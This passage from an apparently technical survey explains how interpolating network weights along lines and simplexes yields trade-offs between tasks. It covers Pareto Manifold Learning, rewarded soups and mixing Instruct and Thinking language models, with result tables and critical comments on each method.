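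No straight line can follow the curved front in the two-weight example. Large networks have more freedom, because many weight settings give the same function. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that for any finite list of continuous functions, some ReLU network has two weight settings such that the line between them passes as close as one likes to every function on the list. In their construction, the two settings differ only in a single bias, which the network treats as an extra input. Moving along the line changes that input, and so changes which function the network computes. The theorem shows that a straight front can exist in a large enough network, but not that training will find it.

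The plain method can miss part of the front when the tasks' losses differ in scale. In a two-weight test problem where one loss was ten times smaller than the other, it found only the part that favoured the larger loss. Dividing each loss by its recent average fixed this for 20 of 25 pairs of starting points. On real data, Dimitriadis and colleagues more often scale each task's gradient to length 1.

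The method also draws several values of t for each batch, and can add a penalty if a network closer to the task 1 end has a higher task 1 loss than one further away. The paper's formula for this penalty swaps the two losses, so it would penalise the correct order. Drawing four values per batch takes four passes through the network, so the single training run can require several times the computation of joint training.

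### Trained lines and simplexes for one task

The idea of training a whole line comes from work on single tasks. In *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021) trained lines, curves and simplexes from random endpoints in the same way, using the same loss at every point. With nothing to keep them apart, the two ends of a line drifted to a distance of only 13 in weight space on CIFAR-10, and the networks on the line made similar mistakes. To push the endpoints toward being perpendicular, the method adds the squared cosine similarity of two endpoints to the loss. Pareto Manifold Learning has no such term, but its two ends train on different mixtures of tasks, which pulls them apart.

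The network at the midpoint of such a line was usually more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way. Wortsman and colleagues also showed that two networks can differ as much in their mistakes as independently trained ones do and still be joined by a straight low-loss line. They trained a line on ImageNet for 300 passes over the data and took two networks from just beyond its ends. Neither was more accurate than an ordinary network trained for 100 passes, but averaging their predictions gave higher accuracy than averaging the predictions of two of those ordinary networks.

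In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues instead start from finished networks and keep them fixed. They add connecting points one at a time, which form simplexes with the networks, and train each point to keep the average loss inside the simplexes low and their volume large. They could add ten such points between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. When they added an eleventh, the volume fell from a peak of about 100,000 to about 0.0001. All the networks they sampled from these simplexes classified more than 98% of the training images correctly.

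This is encouraging for finding one network for two tasks, because a large region of networks that do task 1 well gives us many candidates that might also do task 2. But Benton and colleagues measured only one task, and the region may contain no network that does both.

### The fronts on real data

Dimitriadis and colleagues ran experiments on five datasets in which every example has a label for every task. MultiMNIST puts two handwritten digits in one picture, and MultiMNIST-3 puts three. The tasks in Census are to predict a person's age group and education level, and those in UTKFace are to predict age, gender and ethnicity from a picture of a face. CityScapes has street photographs, and the network labels each pixel and estimates its distance.

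On the two-digit and Census data, accuracy on one task rose along the line while accuracy on the other fell, and the trained lines covered a wider range of trade-offs than methods that give a single network. With three tasks, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested 66 networks spread over the triangle. Accuracy on each task was highest near that task's corner and changed gradually across the triangle. On UTKFace, most networks in the triangle did well on each task, so the trade-off was mild.

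The table compares the lines with joint training on the average of the task losses. Each score is a mean over three runs and is an accuracy in percent unless the row is labeled otherwise.

| Data and task | Separate networks | Joint training | Best on the trained line or triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMNIST, first digit | – | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| MultiMNIST, second digit | – | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Census, age | – | 82.7 | 83.0 |
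| Census, education | – | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| UTKFace, age (error, lower is better) | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| UTKFace, gender | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 81.2 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| CityScapes, pixel labels (overlap score) | 71.0 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| CityScapes, distance (error, lower is better) | 0.0141 | 0.0192 | 0.0141 |

The trained line beats joint training in every row, but the comparison favours the line. Each entry in the last column is the best score on that task anywhere on the line, so the two MultiMNIST scores may come from different networks, while both joint training scores come from the same network. Picking the best of about a dozen networks also raises the score a little by chance.

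Dimitriadis and colleagues also report the hypervolume, which for two accuracies is the area of the pairs of scores that some network on the line matches or beats. On MultiMNIST it was 0.907 for joint training and 0.916 to 0.920 for the three trained lines. This measure hardly distinguishes one network that is good at both tasks from two specialists. A single network with the best scores of the first run, 96.8% and 95.1%, would give an area of 0.9206. Two networks that each had one of those scores and were two points worse on the other task would give 0.9202.

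The largest gain is on CityScapes, where the line matches the separate network's distance error and joint training is 36% worse. Balancing the gradients may explain part of this gain. A joint-training method that evens out the influence of the two tasks' gradients reached a distance error of 0.0151 and an overlap score of 70.8, better than the line on pixel labels and only slightly worse on distance.

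Like joint training, the method needs the data for all tasks in one place, so it can't combine two finished networks. Its advantage over joint training is that it offers a choice of trade-offs, and for two tasks this requires storing only two sets of weights. Pareto HyperNetworks, an earlier method in which a second network generates the weights for each trade-off, needs about 100 times as many weights.

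### Lines read off after separate training

When copies of one pretrained model have already learned different tasks, different points on the line between them can give different trade-offs without any training of the line. Each point is a network made by averaging the copies' weights in some proportion. PAINT does this with a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) does it with models tuned on different rewards. A reward is a score for a model's output, often from a second network trained on human judgments, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its outputs score higher.

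1. Make one copy of the model for each reward.
2. Tune each copy on its own reward.
3. Mix the weights of the copies in any proportions, and choose the proportions afterwards by testing a few on held-out examples.

For the main experiments, Rame and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, to write summaries. One reward, R₁, favoured completeness and the other, R₂, favoured factual accuracy. For comparison, they tuned a separate model on each of several mixtures (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂. They measured each front by the area between it and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better.

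| Task | Interpolated line | Training each mixture |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions (two measures of word overlap) | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The line did worse on news summaries, where its area was 8% larger, and about the same on the other two tasks. It also did slightly worse for a simulated humanoid learning to walk, where one reward was for speed alone and the other also penalised forceful movements. Tuning directly on the average of these two rewards gave a somewhat better balance than any point on the line.

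The shortfall tends to grow as the rewards conflict more. For image captions, the line beat separate training when the two measures were similar, but lost to it when one of them was METEOR, which pulled the model away from the other measures. For an image generator tuned on two similar measures of beauty, the line was better than training on the mixture. Some networks on the line scored higher on the first measure than the network trained only on that measure. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging weights also reduces the random variation between training runs.

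Their theory shows how much the line can lose. Suppose each loss rises as a parabola from its own solution, with curvatures along the same directions for both tasks, and suppose each solution has a loss of Δ on the other task. Let M be the largest ratio between the two tasks' curvatures in any direction. In terms of losses instead of rewards, the best point on the line is worse than the best compromise by at most

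μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)²Δ / (μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M),

where μ is the weight on task 2. In the example at the start of this section, M = 10, Δ = 1.1 and μ = ½, which gives 0.184. That is exactly the gap between the midpoint and the best compromise, 0.275 − 0.091. If we replace each 0.1 in the losses by 0.5, M falls to 2 and the midpoint's loss of 0.375 is close to the best possible, 0.333. If both tasks have the same curvature in every direction, M is 1 and the line contains the best compromise for every μ.

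The line misses the best compromise because it uses the same mixing share for every weight. In the example, the best compromise moves x 1/11 of the way from the task 1 network to the task 2 network, and y 10/11 of the way. Methods that choose a separate share for each part of the network, such as the Fourier paths in the section on continual learning, can come closer to it.

Rame and colleagues show that each reward along the line is at least as high as the value interpolated between the two ends, and this still held when they doubled the length of the tuning runs. As the example shows, a line can pass this test and still be far from the front, so the comparison with networks trained separately on mixtures of the rewards is stronger evidence for the approach. The line needs only two training runs for two rewards, so a small loss of quality is easy to accept when users' preferences vary.

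### Quick answers and long reasoning

Some developers publish a language model in two versions, an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Thinking" version that first writes out long chains of reasoning. Here the two goals are accurate answers and short ones. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* mixes the two versions' weights, with λ as the Thinking model's share. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Length is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, relative to the Thinking model's.

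| λ | Accuracy (%) | Length (%) | Answers with explicit reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 78.4 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 53 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 73 | 100 |
| 1 (Thinking) | 88.2 | 100 | 100 |

(The paper gives 37.5% for the length of the Instruct model's answers, but its figures for the five problem sets average 32%.)

The mixture at λ = 0.7 is more accurate than the Thinking model and produces 27% less text, so the Thinking model is not on the Pareto front. Accuracy and length change fairly smoothly along the line, but explicit reasoning goes from appearing in none of the answers at λ = 0.3 to appearing in all of them at λ = 0.7.

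The line is less even for a second pair, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy over all five problem sets rises steadily from 34.6% to 67.3%. But on the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, the mixture at λ = 0.5 solves 20%, no more than the direct-answer model, and writes about ten times as much. At λ = 0.7, the mixture writes slightly more than the reasoning model and solves fewer problems (36.7% against 43.3%), so the reasoning model dominates it. The paper does not compare the line with models trained for each balance, so it is unclear how far even the good mixtures are from the front.

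One can also choose λ separately for each question. Choosing it with a small model that scores the candidate values reached 91.6% on the Qwen3-4B problems at 71% of the Thinking model's length, compared with 89.9% at 73% for the fixed share of 0.7. As with MASS, each question needs its own merged network, and merging the weights takes about five seconds unless both models are already in the processor's memory.
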